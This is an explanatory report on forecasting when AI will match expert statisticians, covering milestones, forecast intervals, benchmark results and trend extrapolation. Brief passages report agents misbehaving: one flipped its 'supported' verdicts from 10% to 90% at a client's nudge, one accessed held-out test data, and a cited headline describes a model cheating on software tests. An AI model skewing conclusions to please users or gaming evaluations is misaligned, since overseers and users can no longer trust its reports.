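# When AI will match expert statisticians: mid-century forecasts, their intervals and the spread of expert views

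## What counts as expert statistician level and how a forecast of its date is stated

Statistics is the science of learning from data. Its researchers develop methods, prove when those methods work, and apply them in medicine, economics, genetics and many other fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of this work, and forecasters want to know when AI will do all of it as well as the best people do. *Expert statistician level* means the ability to do a top research statistician's work, from framing the question to defending the conclusion, at least as well as that person.

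Forecasts of when AI will match expert statisticians run from a few years to many decades. Several large surveys put the median date for broad human-level AI near 2050, but no known survey asks specifically about expert statisticians. Forecasters disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because they are dating different events. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, announced that one system had solved nine of ten problems in fields that included statistics. A forecaster who thinks of statistics as theorem-proving may conclude that the date is close or already past. Earlier that year Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, gave three somewhat older models eight proof problems from current statistical research. The models could carry out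 a proof strategy but often failed to pick one, and people still decided what was worth proving. A forecaster who expects an expert statistician to make that decision can accept the October result and still expect to wait decades.

### What a research statistician does

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, divide a statistician's job into four functions: architect, methodologist, evaluator and steward of evidence. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new treatment saves lives. The architect has to choose the *target quantity*, the exact number that would answer the question. It could be the average effect over all patients, the effect among those who received the treatment, or the value of a rule for deciding whom to treat. These are different numbers, even when they are estimated from the same records. Sosa and Betancourt warn that an AI system may answer an easier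 question than the one asked, which they call "target substitution". For example, when asked whether the treatment reduces mortality, it may fit a model that predicts death and report the coefficient on the treatment.

The statistician also decides how to collect the data, or works out how somebody else collected them. At a 2024 panel discussion, printed in full as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026), Abel Rodriguez listed attention to missing values, unrepresentative samples and uncertainty among the field's main strengths. Xihong Lin gave an example from genetics, where 86% of genome-wide studies over twenty years covered European populations. As a result, polygenic risk scores, which predict disease from a person's genes, are only about 50% as accurate in Asian populations as in European ones, and about 25% as accurate in African ones.

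The next step is to build a model and criticise it. Mistakes at this stage may not show in the output. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) cites CellVoyager, an AI system for analysing biological data, where expert feedback called for comparing donors instead of cells. Code for either comparison would run without an error message, but comparing cells would treat a thousand cells from one donor as if they were a thousand independent patients.

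Statisticians also prove properties of their methods. One problem Sun and colleagues set was to derive the exact variance of an estimator that geneticists use to measure a trait's heritability. When no existing method fits, statisticians invent one. Sosa and Betancourt see a need for new methods wherever an analyst, human or AI, revises the variables, the model or the prompt after seeing intermediate results, because the usual theory assumes a procedure fixed in advance and applied once. Finally, somebody must defend the conclusion by explaining what follows from the data, with what limits, and who is accountable for acting on it.

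Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician whom Chen (2026) interviewed for *Statistician 2.0*, says an expert's value lies in knowing why a method works and when not to use it. His scientific collaborators tell him they can handle the basics themselves. When a dataset is too large to process at once, for example, analysts split it into chunks, fit a regression in each, and average the slopes, which Meng says can give a badly biased answer. A statistician would instead add up the sums used to calculate each slope. For a line through the origin, the slope is Σxy/Σx². If one chunk gives 10/10 and another gives 2/1, the average of the two slopes is 1.5, whereas adding the numerators and the denominators gives 12/11, or about 1.09, which is the slope for the whole dataset.

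Statisticians do not fully agree on what makes a top statistician. On the 2024 panel, Eric Xing complained that the field values rigour and elegance above usefulness, and argued that understanding has value only when it leads to prediction or discovery. A system that predicted superbly but proved nothing might rank very high by his standard, but would not rank at all by the standard of the theory journals. This disagreement is a good reason to forecast separate parts of the job as well as the whole.

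### Three milestones and a test for each

A *milestone* is a capability defined precisely enough that people can agree whether a system has it. The three milestones here range from writing proofs to doing a statistician's complete job, and present results suggest that they are in order of increasing difficulty.

**Milestone A: the system proves research-level theorems in statistics when someone states them for it.** Most of a test already exists. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected results that mathematicians had proved in at most eight pages but not published, and had an outside expert check every human proof. They tried public models on the candidates and dropped two that followed quickly from existing literature. Each AI system then got one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours for the set and no human input. Two or three specialists rated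 each solution without knowing which system had written it. The possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the top two counted as a pass. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

A version for statistics would need problems only from that field, and more of them, because nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, by the standard 95% calculation. It would also need a human comparison, because the contributors solved their own problems at their own pace, which shows little about how other specialists would do on the same list. A fair test might use forty unpublished theorems from across statistics and give leading specialists a month for each. A system would reach milestone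 A if blind referees passed at least 90% of its proofs, and at least as large a share of its proofs as of the specialists'. The human comparison would be expensive, so a cheaper version could drop it and keep the 90% threshold.

How hard it is to prove a stated theorem depends on what is supplied with the statement. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of theorems from six journals, posed at three levels. At the easy level the model receives the prerequisite lemmas as given; at the medium level it must prove them as well; at the hard level it receives none and must construct the whole proof itself. GPT-5.4 scored 68% at the easy level and 51% at the hard one. An AI judge marked the answers, so the drop is more informative than either score. Milestone A corresponds to the hard level, because the person who sets the problem supplies only the statement and its assumptions,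 and the system must find everything else.

Even a theorem's assumptions take work, because phrases such as "under the usual regularity conditions" stand for a good deal of mathematics, as Coretto (2026) observes in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*. In his view, when AI produces the proofs and software verifies them, people still have to read what the theorem claims and what it assumes, including that unstated mathematics. A system could reach milestone A while people still did the work on assumptions.

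**Milestone B: the system carries out an applied analysis from a vague question to a defensible answer.** Existing tests do some of this work for the system. In P-Bench, the benchmark in *Fisher-R1* (2026), the agent receives a described question and a data file, chooses a method, runs its own code, and returns a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the hypothesis, which are checked against a hidden answer key. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) left data cleaning and the choice of estimator to the AI analysts but gave them the hypothesis and the target quantity. *StatABench* (2026) reasonably objects that problems with a single correct answer miss the interpretive side of statistical analysis, and uses an AI judge to mark open-ended reports.

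*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) comes closer to what milestone B requires. Reviewers with PhD-level training read summaries of analyses without knowing that an AI agent had produced them, and judged whether each had a methodological error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. They made 120 judgements on 40 analyses. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also accepted as sound some analyses that had reached opposite answers to the same question. One reviewer's verdict of "no major error" is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

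The test for milestone B should compare the system with leading applied statisticians working from the same vague brief. Each would question the client, submit a report, and reply in writing to a critic. Five reviewers, blind to authorship, would then mark major errors, including a wrong target quantity, and say which report they would rather defend. A system reaches the milestone when, across about thirty briefs, its reports contain major errors no more often than the experts' reports and reviewers prefer them at least half the time. A few briefs should ask questions that the data cannot settle, since a good statistician would say so.

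**Milestone C** is reached when a system does the whole job of a top researcher, including choosing problems that matter. Nobody has a ready-made test for this. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proof, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring it in AI systems. One possible test would give a system a year, the literature, a computing budget, scientific collaborators and no assigned problem. Twenty senior statisticians would then read its five best papers mixed with papers by prize-winning researchers, all anonymised. They would rank the papers for importance, and rank them again five years later, when it is known which ones other researchers use. The system passes if its papers rank about as high as the prize-winners' papers both times.

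This test has faults because taste varies and anonymity is hard to keep in a field where people recognise each other's work. The five-year delay also means that no one can confirm a system has reached the milestone until five years later. A forecast therefore has to give either the year of the work or the year of confirmation, and the year of the work is the better choice.

### Choices that move the date

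Two forecasters can both have milestone C in mind and still differ by many years because they define its details differently, including which humans the system must match. Meng distinguishes a master's graduate, who knows how to do things, from a PhD, who also knows why and when not to. A system will presumably match the master's graduate sooner. Expertise also varies by subfield, and no one person commands the whole field. Dan Nettleton, on the 2024 panel, wanted statisticians to share a smaller common core so that their collective knowledge could grow. The tests above require a system to match the leading specialist in every subfield, which is harder than matching one leading statistician in her own speciality.

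Forecasters also differ on what share of tasks an AI must be able to do and how reliably it must do them. At least one system solved each problem in First Proof's third batch, but no system solved all ten, and the last tenth of any job is likely to contain its hardest parts. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI proofs tended to set out routine steps in detail while glossing over the most difficult ones, which leaves an expert with much of the checking. The third batch therefore penalised wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale, from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or better counting as correct. Siege, a proof tool from the AI company Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Whether that record is better than seven correct answers and three wrong ones depends on what the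 user needs.

Systems also differ in cost. In the third batch, ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several AI models repeatedly, solved nine problems for $1,888, or about $210 each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. Both amounts are small compared with a specialist's pay for the weeks a proof can take, so a cost condition hardly changes the date of milestone A. It could matter more for milestone C if a system has to run for months.

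Whether human help is allowed may matter most. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports solving an open problem in robust statistics with GPT-5 Pro in a few weeks, and estimates that it could have taken several months without the model. The model sometimes gave incorrect references and skipped details that took him days to fill in. Sun and colleagues also had to add a short hint, reference or clarification in three of their four successful cases. If such help is allowed, AI was producing new results in statistical theory by 2025. The three milestones exclude human help, except for a client's answers to factual questions.

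Last, a forecast can concern capability or use. *Capability* means that a system exists that could do the work if given the task. *Use* means that hospitals, companies, journals and regulators rely on it. Use may lag far behind capability. Sosa and Betancourt separate competence from institutional responsibility because even a very capable system cannot by itself take on the authority to accept a risk or the accountability for harm. An institution might therefore keep a human statistician in charge long after milestone C. Use can also run ahead of capability, when people hand their analyses to systems well short of expert level. The date of public release is a third date, between the other two. First Proof's rules admit only publicly available models, and a laboratory may have something stronger in-house. Milestones A, B and C concern capability in any system that independent judges can examine.

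The large surveys cover even broader events: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers; full automation of labour (FAOL), when every occupation is fully automatable; and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways.

### The forecast as a curve

A date forecast is a set of probabilities, one for each year. The *cumulative probability curve* shows the chance that the milestone has happened by the end of each year. If T is the year in which it happens, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and it can only rise or stay level. Here is an invented forecaster's curve for milestone C:

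| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

The other 15% covers everything later. Say the forecaster gives 7% to dates after 2100 and 8% to "never".

The *median date* is the year at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2045. Other *quantiles* are read the same way, so the 25% quantile is 2035 and the 75% quantile is 2070. The most likely years come before the median, because the curve climbs fastest between 2030 and 2035, at about three percentage points a year, and gains only one point a year after 2045. A forecaster whose median is 2045 also gives a one-in-ten chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 and roughly a one-in-seven chance that it does not arrive this century. The forecast has no finite average date, because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives.

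The probability given to "not this century" causes much confusion because some forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the median date assuming the milestone happens by 2100. For the curve above, this is the year it reaches half of 85%, or 42.5%. Drawing straight lines between the points puts that at about 2042, close to the unconditional median of 2045. A second forecaster whose curve has the same shape but who gives 40% to "not this century" would also have a conditional median of about 2042, but her unconditional median would be about 2066. If she gave more than 50% to "not this century", her conditional median would stay the same, but she would have no unconditional median before 2100.

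Doing the whole job (C) includes proving theorems (A) and carrying out applied analyses (B), so a forecaster cannot consistently give C a higher chance than either A or B of being reached by 2040, or by any other date.

### Three intervals that share one name

Reports of forecasts often attach a range of years and call it a confidence interval. The phrase can refer to any of three things.

A *belief interval* is the range to which one forecaster, or one combined forecast, assigns a stated probability. In the invented example, the central 50% belief interval runs from 2035 to 2070, with a quarter of the probability before it and a quarter after. A central 90% interval would start at the 5% quantile, sometime before 2030, but it has no upper end because 8% of the probability is on "never" and the curve levels off at 92%, below the 95% needed. The interval should therefore be reported as open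 at the top.

The *spread of views* is how far apart different people's answers are. If five forecasters give medians of 2031, 2038, 2045, 2060 and 2090, the spread is 59 years. This doesn't measure how sure each forecaster is, since all five could have belief intervals only a few years wide. The spread could also be zero while the uncertainty is very large, if all five answered 2045 but each allowed for anything from 2030 to the next century.

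A *sampling interval* shows how much a survey's result might have changed if other people had responded. Only this one is a confidence interval in the strict statistical sense, a range from a procedure that captures the population's true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. If 400 researchers answer and their median is 2045, the sampling interval might be 2042 to 2049. With four times as many respondents, it would be roughly half as wide, but the spread of views and each person's belief interval would not narrow as a result.

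Sosa and Betancourt make the general point that a standard error may describe variation within one model while leaving out measurement error, the choice of model and changes in the population. A sampling interval around a survey median omits even more, because it describes the respondents' opinions rather than the future. The interval could be 2042 to 2049 even if a typical respondent gave a one-in-four chance of the milestone coming after 2070 or never.

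## Measuring how close AI systems are to expert statisticians

A forecaster drawing such a curve has to know how capable AI systems are now. There is less evidence for the harder milestones. Researchers have tested AI on hundreds of research-level proofs, but on only a handful of data analyses that allow some comparison with people, and on two open-ended research questions. Results go out of date within months, so it matters which model produced each score.

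### Milestone A: proving stated theorems

The largest test of proof in statistics is StatEval, which Lu and colleagues compiled from teaching materials and journals. The easier part contains 22,262 problems from textbooks, exams and university courses, up to doctoral level. On a sample of 1,000 of these, the best models score about 90%, and even Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest tested, scores 75%. Textbook statistics problems therefore no longer distinguish between the leading models.

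The harder part contains 84,179 proof tasks, which software extracted from 6,953 articles published in six journals between 2000 and 2025. A theorem rarely makes sense on its own, because it may use a symbol defined ten pages earlier. In one article, E and V looked like the usual signs for expectation and variance but meant something else. The software therefore gathers the definitions and assumptions for each theorem and maps which earlier results its proof relies on. It uses this map to set three levels of difficulty, which differ in how much help the model gets from those earlier results. Of the tasks, 40,366 are easy, 22,013 are medium and 21,800 are hard.

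To save money, Lu and colleagues tested the models on only 300 theorems, all from 2024 and 2025, and posed each one at all three levels. Their results for six of the eight models were:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 66 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 54 | 42 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 55 | 52 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 49 | 37 |
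| Llama 4 Maverick | 38 | 27 | 22 |

These numbers are average marks out of 100, with partial credit. An AI model first compares each answer with the published proof. If the answer takes the same route, an AI judge gives credit for each correct step. If it takes a different route, the judge gives one mark for logic and another for technical accuracy, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. The judge marks every answer three times, and the final score is the average.

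GPT-5.4's hard-level score of 51 could therefore mean that it proved about half the theorems completely and made no progress on the rest, or that it got every proof about half right and finished none. Milestone A requires complete proofs, so the pass rate would be about 50% in the first case and zero in the second. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same family, which may have helped GPT-5.4 rank first.

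Scores also vary with the kind of theorem. On a subset of 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 89 on results about the exact distribution of a quantity, where a standard transformation is often enough. It averaged 57 on asymptotic results, which describe how a method behaves as the sample grows and make up much of theoretical statistics. These groups are small, at about 12 and 42 tasks respectively. When Lu and colleagues supplied related proofs from older articles, GPT-5.4's hard-level score on this subset rose from 52 to 61, so some of the difficulty is recalling the right technique.

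Partial credit can hide a failed proof. One task was to prove that hidden bias can make a treatment with no average benefit produce exactly the same data as a treatment that works. The model constructed a distribution that matched the data but never verified that the treatment had no benefit under that distribution, so its argument proved nothing. When it had related proofs to consult, it verified this condition.

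*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) uses a stricter standard, marking each proof as a pass or a fail. It takes lemmas, the smaller results that support a paper's main theorems, from mathematics papers posted online in a single recent week, so a model is unlikely to have seen the proofs in training. In the first batch, 79 of the 376 lemmas came from probability or statistical theory. The best model's pass rate rose from 12% on lemmas from August 2025 to 30% in February 2026 and 41% in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 proved 49 of 120 lemmas.

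The 41% depends heavily on which model grades the proofs. GPT-5.5 graded its own and was the strictest judge. Gemini 3.1 accepted 66% of the same proofs, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52%. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs from the first batch and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those the AI judges had accepted, depending on the model, but they had not yet reviewed the later batches. The April figure has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way, and probably more, because the lemmas came from only 31 papers and lemmas from the same paper tend to be similar. The rise since August is hard to interpret because Peyronnet and colleagues changed their selection rules after the first batch to remove lemmas that were already known.

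Newer systems do much better on comparable work, as First Proof's October results show. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a private collection of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When that tier opened in July 2025, with an earlier version of the problem set, the best score was about 5%. A correct final answer is weaker evidence than a correct proof, since a model can reach it by a faulty argument. Still, the StatEval and LemmaBench scores are for models from spring 2026, and a forecaster who treated them as current would forecast milestone A too late.

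A pass rate like ProofCouncil's nine out of ten would just meet milestone A's threshold, so a system may already have reached the milestone or be close to it. Forecasters lack a larger test, confined to statistics, that could show whether one has.

### Milestone B: from a vague question to a defensible answer

Applied analysis also starts from textbook knowledge, and even small models now have a good deal of it. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had people mark the answers that small open models gave to 50 questions on topics such as hypothesis testing and regression. Correctness counted for 40% of the mark, explanation for 35% and interpretation for 25%. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, averaged 4.4 out of 5. A version of Mistral improved from 3.2 to 4.3 after extra training on statistical material. Nagarkar and colleagues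 compare this to the level of a statistics student. However, people only marked the answers, so the study doesn't directly compare models with statisticians. The leading systems are also far larger than the models tested.

An analyst also has to choose the right method. More than half of the 425 tasks in P-Bench, the benchmark in *Fisher-R1*, count as hard. Some need a specialised technique, such as Cox regression for the time until an event. Others contain a trap, such as a few extreme values that make a simple test give a clear but wrong result. The tasks cover 17 families of methods, and no family accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by using the same method every time. Many applied questions, though, have no single right answer.

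Researchers study such questions by giving the same data to many analysts. In one such study, 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two AI agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole task 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, without human help or memory of its earlier runs.

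The agents' estimates were similar to those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original 73. The estimate's 95% interval included zero in 59% of the human teams' models, 61% of Codex's and 77% of Claude Code's. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the full distributions of estimates for four central survey questions. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, between Codex and the human teams on support for the elderly. But with just 20 human teams, the test could easily miss differences that matter.

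The agents were less reliable at drawing conclusions from their estimates. In a further experiment, they were instructed to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported jumped from 10% to 90%. It had dropped the rule for deriving a verdict from the estimates. A good statistician has to resist a client who wants a particular answer, so this is a serious failure by the standard of milestone B. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* points to the wider risk that AI makes it easy to run many analyses and report only the convenient ones.

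Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to work as researchers who opposed immigration. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. They did better than the human teams in this respect. An earlier reanalysis of those teams had found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with their choice of model and the conclusions they reported.

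A second comparison uses a dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that the answer was yes in 76% of the 29 human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses. The agents' answers fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were spread more evenly.

Agents may also explore fewer approaches than people do. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. The design follows an earlier study in which 164 human teams tested similar questions on different data. On one hypothesis, about the trend in trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%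 a year. Both can be right, because fewer shares changed hands at higher prices. Which number matters depends on the research question, and deciding that is the architect's job in Sosa and Betancourt's scheme.

All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None worked from relative changes, as 58% of teams in the human study had. The wording of the agents' instructions favoured a trend, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet 4.6 agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus 4.6 agent used variance ratios. Agreement among many copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is right.

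Gao and Xiao then let the agents read other AI agents' reviews of their work. Many changed their methods, but the estimates stayed as far apart as before. Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying. If the agents had learned which measure was better, most of the switches would have been in the same direction.

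The human teams in these studies were working researchers rather than leading statisticians, and nobody knows the true answer to the questions they analysed. An agent whose estimates resemble theirs has matched a typical research team, including its mistakes. Predictions are easier to judge because they can be checked against new data. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build programs to sort variable stars into seven types, using about 40,000 examples that experts had labelled. Their agent's program got 86.2% right, averaged over the types, compared with 83.6% for a program that used measurements designed by experts. The agent's program needed 46 measurements per star, and the experts' needed 138.

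This is a win for the AI by Eric Xing's standard of usefulness. But the task came with a fixed target and score, so the agent never had to decide what was worth predicting. An audit during the project also found that an agent had once gained access to the test data while developing a model, which could have inflated the score. Queen and colleagues returned to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and repeated the affected work.

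Statisticians also criticise other people's analyses, and AI agents have begun to do this on real papers. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists reasonable alternatives to a published analysis, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the rest and a fourth checks the code. The system reproduced the main estimates of ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and then ran 1,755 variations. In five of the papers, it found that a stated claim of robustness did not hold in the paper's own data. One agent mislabelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and another built a placebo test, which should detect nothing, in a way that let the real effect influence the result. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the checking agent caught them before a person did. However, AI agents also decided which alternatives were valid, and an expert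 might dispute some of those decisions.

AI is less reliable as a judge of open-ended reports. *StatABench* compares the marks of three AI judges with those of human annotators, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.51, GPT-5 0.25 and Grok-4 0.19. Even Gemini scored only 0.32 on whether the analysis was well grounded, the quality that matters most for milestone B. A convincing test of the milestone will therefore need human reviewers for some time, which will make it slow and expensive.

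Pananos (2026), a statistician who advises doctors at a university medical school for ten hours a week, reports in *What Do You Do When There Are No More Backyards To Play In?* that requests for his help have fallen sharply, and he thinks AI is the reason. He also says that AI makes mistakes far less often than he does. His account is a useful illustration, but falling demand doesn't show that the analyses are good. He argues that many of these doctors' papers are unimportant, so the doctors lose little if the analysis is wrong, and that some doctors avoided consulting him even before AI was available.

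*When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* describes how statisticians question clients about their data, a part of the job that the experiments leave out. Suppose somebody asks an AI agent whether she sleeps longer on days when she walks more, and her data show almost no steps on a few days. A statistician would ask whether she had rested on those days or taken her watch off, because the answer changes what the data mean. The paper reviews existing data-analysis agents and finds little documented support for asking users such questions. Alizadeh's and Gao's agents were given their hypotheses and had no client to question. Milestone B begins with a conversation with the client, so the evidence covers the middle of the job much better than the beginning or the final step of answering a critic.

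### Milestone C: the whole job of a top researcher

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading language-technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. These acceptances are weak evidence because conference reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits five has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted.

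Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a test that is harder to game. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. An AI agent received the central question of each paper, without the paper or its findings, and had to write its own paper. It had six days, $3,000 for AI usage, further computing power for experiments and full access to the web. Members of the original teams, who were hard to fool because they had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

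The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one of the questions, which is close to statistics, the agent had to design a detector for a type of AI model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to warn when new data no longer resembled the data the model learned from. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial changes in the data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper claiming that no such detector could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a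 huge leap", because the failure of a few candidates doesn't show that every candidate must fail. A statistician should recognise the error, since a small study that finds no effect is poor evidence that there is none. The agent finished with 59% of its AI usage budget unspent.

The other agent made similar mistakes on a question about the personalities of language models. Both agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a better idea. Their early hypotheses were reasonable, and the original researchers said they resembled their own first attempts. The agents fell short after those ideas failed, when they had to judge whether to run a stronger test or change direction.

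Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported experiments to support a more impressive conclusion. They had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. A majority had expected the agents to pick out favourable results, and nearly all had expected them to get stuck in an endless loop of technical errors, which didn't happen. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

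Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its developer's software. The model improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the distribution had changed. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, again ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution. The first result was therefore not unique to one model or one piece of software.

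This study supports only cautious conclusions. It covers two questions, both in machine learning, and the reviewers had already answered those questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had failed to solve the problem. Some members of the core team openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and this could have affected the design or the interpretation. More capable models have also appeared since. The authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or got stuck on an early idea. This matters for a forecast because better software might stop agents from getting stuck fairly soon, while poor judgement could take longer to fix.

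The test was easier than milestone C, though, because people supplied the research question and the standard was acceptance at a good conference rather than work on a par with prize-winners. An agent that fails this test is therefore unlikely to reach milestone C. Queen and colleagues add a small piece of evidence from biology, where their system did better when an expert chose which hypotheses to pursue than when the system chose them.

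| Milestone | Best current evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: proves stated theorems | ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten research problems in October 2026. On StatEval's hard level, GPT-5.4 scored 51 out of 100, as Lu and colleagues report. | No test of the newest systems on many unpublished statistics theorems, with human referees and a human comparison |
| B: takes an applied analysis from a vague question to a defensible answer | Alizadeh and colleagues found agents' estimates close to human teams' on the same data, but a leading instruction raised one agent's "supported" verdicts from 10% to 90%. | No comparison with leading statisticians that begins with a vague question and ends with a reply to a critic |
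| C: does the whole job of a top researcher | Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering, but reviewers from the original teams rejected both papers. | Only two questions, neither from a statistics journal and both supplied by people, so no evidence on choosing problems that matter |

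## Projecting current trends to a date, and the case for an early one

A forecaster who wants to get a date from test scores must estimate how fast systems are improving and how far they have left to go. The simplest way is to extend a measured trend until it reaches a chosen threshold. For long software tasks, this gives dates between late 2027 and the early 2030s. Forecasters who expect an early date add that computers can check much of a statistician's work, that statistics needs little laboratory work, and that AI may speed up AI research. These arguments make a strong case that milestone A is near and a fair case for an early milestone B. The case for an early milestone C is weaker, because most of the measured progress is on tasks where somebody else chose the problem and a computer could score the answer.

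### From a doubling time to a date

The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so the time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long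 the agent works.

In January METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

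A date follows from a short formula:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the threshold is one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching it from 16 hours takes about seven doublings, a 125-fold increase. If each doubling takes 89 days, seven doublings from March 2026 end in late 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months, and four months gives mid-2028. At 196 days per doubling, the date is about the end of 2029. A date of 2050 would need about 3.4 years per doubling, more than six times the longest of these doubling times.

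The answer also depends on the success rate and the threshold. For an 80% success rate, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon as four hours. The table shows the result for each combination:

| Success rate and threshold | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, one working year | 7.0 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | end of 2029 |
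| 80%, one working year | 9.0 | spring 2028 | early 2029 | start of 2031 |
| 50%, five working years | 9.3 | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | early 2031 |
| 80%, five working years | 11.3 | end of 2028 | end of 2029 | spring 2032 |

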